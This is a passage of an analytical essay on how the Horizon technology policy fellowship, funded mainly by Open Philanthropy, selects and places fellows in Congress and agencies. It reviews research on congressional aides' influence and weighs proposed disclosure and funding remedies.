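The evidence on selection is better because the program published its criteria. In its 2021 announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy said that, besides seniority, it would largely look for three things. The first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", and the others were fit for policy work and some knowledge of emerging technology. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral aims. Open Philanthropy also said the fellowship was meant to enlarge the community of people working where US policy meets its longtermist work.

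Staff answered applicants' questions on the same forum, posting under the name Technology Policy Fellowship. They said one difference from TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships was that they were "particularly excited" about people who shared the funder's focus. Applicants had to explain in writing how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals for technology's effects on society, and to propose a policy that the government should adopt.

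By August 2022 the wording was softer. In a document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It added that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. In the call for the 2023 class, people could qualify through an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, or through relevant experience or expertise. By October 2023 Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the sentence about shared interests. In the 2027 call, Horizon asks for people who want to work on "the hardest problems in emerging technology policy" and doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

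Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. This could be literally true, because someone can be interested in a danger and still think it unlikely. But an applicant who considered catastrophic AI risk "speculative science fiction", as the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian does, would have struggled to write a convincing statement about sharing Open Philanthropy's goals. All 15 members of the first class applied under the 2021 criteria.

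It is harder to tell how Horizon selects people now. It may have dropped the criterion or just the wording, and applicants can easily find out who its main donor has been. Its calls now also reach people through university career offices, which probably bring in more applicants unconnected to effective altruism than the movement's forum did. Horizon could settle much of this by anonymously surveying applicants about AI risk and publishing the answers of accepted and rejected applicants side by side.

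Funders' influence is easier to see in the subjects fellows cover. Horizon pays for experts on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, so a senator can get a free specialist in engineered viruses through Horizon, but not one in housing. TechCongress covers a wider range of technology issues, and says its 2026 fellows work on data privacy, online safety and digital services as well as AI. Even a Horizon fellow with no strong opinions gives an office more time for the subjects that Horizon's donors consider important.

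### What party balance can show

In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is good evidence that Horizon doesn't choose fellows or offices to help one party. Horizon's think-tank hosts also support this, since they have included the conservative Heritage Foundation and the more centrist RAND Corporation.

Placing fellows with both parties is much weaker evidence about whether they were selected for their views on AI, because those views don't divide neatly by party. Blumenthal and Hawley worked together on licensing, and Banks and Warren on Nvidia. A funder who wanted Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously would need supporters in both parties, so it would have reason to place fellows with both.

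The fellows who published essays against apocalyptic views of AI and against heavy regulation are better evidence, because a strict ideological test would probably have kept them out. But nobody has published a count of how many fellows share their views, and a program can heavily favor one side and still accept some people from the other.

### Whether one aide can change what a member does

Selection matters only if aides affect what members of Congress do. Two large studies of the House have found that aides have some influence of their own, though mostly on things other than whether a member votes with the left or the right. Political scientists had previously treated aides mostly as extensions of their bosses.

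Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied aides who had worked for more than one member. If aides carry their methods and opinions from job to job, members who have employed the same aide should behave more alike than their party, district and seniority would predict. Montgomery and Nyhan tested this in seven Congresses, from 1997 to the start of 2011. They estimated how much a member's score, such as effectiveness at passing bills, changes when the average score of the members linked to them by shared aides rises by one point.

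The estimated effect on effectiveness was 0.043 points, counting only senior aides such as chiefs of staff. The effect on voting was 0.028 when policy aides were also counted, and about zero for senior aides alone. These effects are very small. If the linked members became more conservative by one standard deviation (a typical difference between members), the member's own voting record would be expected to move by about 3% of a standard deviation.

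The study also checked whether similar offices simply hire similar people, by repeating the analysis with junior aides, who shouldn't affect votes or bills, and with aides who moved between the offices only later. The results weren't clearly different from zero, but they were too imprecise to rule out this explanation. Similar research in the Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico houses found no consistent evidence that members who shared aides voted more alike.

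Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, found much larger effects on how many bills an office writes. They used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 aides who changed offices. If an aide's new office starts writing more bills and the old one writes fewer, the aide was probably productive. From thousands of these moves, they estimated that aides account for about 40% of the gap between offices that write many bills and those that write few.

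Aides had much less effect on whether those bills leaned left or right. Members accounted for about 70% of the differences between offices, and within each party aides seemed to make the bills slightly more moderate. On a second scale, which covers disagreements that don't follow the usual party lines, aides accounted for 78% of the differences. AI policy often cuts across party lines too, so an aide's own views may matter more there than usual. This is tentative, because political scientists have trouble saying what the second scale measures. Kao and Ji also assumed that the people who contribute most to writing bills have the most control over their contents.

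A third study looked at what happened after the House suddenly abolished the staffs of its caucuses, which are groups of members with a shared interest, in 1995. The members who had led those caucuses became less effective at passing bills, according to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*. The comparison is more convincing than most because the cut affected only some members, but it's evidence about how much help members had rather than whose ideas they adopted.

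None of these studies measured the effect of fellows paid by outside organizations, who wouldn't appear on the House payroll that Kao and Ji used. A fellow could matter more than an average aide. A House office can have at most 18 full-time staff, and about a quarter of House aides work on legislation, so a full office has four or five legislative aides. One fellow would add at least a fifth to that group and might be its only AI specialist. But fellows usually arrive without contacts in Congress and leave after a year or two, which limits what they can change.

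### What the proposed remedies would do

Critics and legal scholars have suggested several ways to limit funders' influence. They differ widely in how much expertise they would cost.

| Remedy | Effect on direction | Effect on selection | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of funders | Makes it riskier | Lets offices take it into account | Very little |
| Barring fellows from their funder's subjects | Mostly prevents it | Mostly prevents it | Nearly all, for AI fellows |
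| Pooled funding from many donors | Weakens each donor's leverage | Little, if the donors agree with each other | Little |
| Department-head approval for senior posts | Little | Adds a check on who gets them | Little |
| Yearly public reports by agencies | Makes it easier to investigate | Shows who supplies the people | Very little |

Full disclosure, which former congressman David Skaggs wants, should cover more than donors' names. A senator who saw a list of donors in 2021 wouldn't have learned from it that the program was looking for people aligned with the funder's priorities. Programs should also publish their selection criteria and keep the old versions online. Offices could list the main bills each fellow works on, which would have answered the question about Banks. Some would object because staff work is normally confidential, and a few donors might stop giving if they couldn't stay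 anonymous.

Tim Stretton's proposal to ban fellows from working on a funder's subjects would do the most to stop both kinds of influence, but it would also remove nearly all the AI expertise. A milder rule could let fellows explain how AI models work but not draft bills or recommend votes. That would keep much of the expertise and make it harder for funders to direct fellows' work. It would do less about selection, because a fellow who thinks engineered pandemics are the main danger will probably spend more of a briefing on them than on biased hiring software.

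Another rule would bar fellows from working on bills that their funder is campaigning for. This would work for a company with a few clear interests, but it would be hard to apply to Coefficient Giving, which funds so many policy groups that at least one probably has a position on any major AI bill.

Pooled funding is the best protection against funders directing a program, because a program with many donors can afford to refuse one of them. Horizon already has a similar arrangement, with tax filings listing 11 funders that gave it $30.1 million from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave 39% of the total. Horizon could probably survive losing that much money, though it would hurt.

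Pooling donors' money does little to change who gets selected if all the donors want the same kind of fellow. It would help more if some donors cared mainly about discrimination or privacy and an independent panel chose the fellows. But donors with such different priorities might not want to pay for each other's. Pooling also doesn't end suspicion about individual donors. The Federation of American Scientists' pool had 20 contributors, but the inclusion of Eric Schmidt's money still raised suspicion.

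Cui and colleagues propose that department heads approve people on IPA assignments in federal agencies who fill continuing posts with real authority. This is mainly meant to avoid constitutional challenges, but it would also make a senior official responsible for each choice. They would not require approval for junior staff such as data scientists, because waiting for it would remove the speed that makes the assignments useful.

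They also want the Office of Personnel Management to publish a yearly report with the number of people on assignment and the average share of the cost that each side pays. For senior people, roughly those at grade 15 or above, it would also list names, posts, home institutions and pay arrangements. This would make it much easier to find out who works where, and the government would lose little expertise. But a report that named Horizon as the home institution wouldn't reveal Horizon's donors, and a mid-career fellow on $130,000 would probably appear only in the total. Neither change would apply to Congress, where the fellows for Heinrich, Blumenthal and Banks worked.
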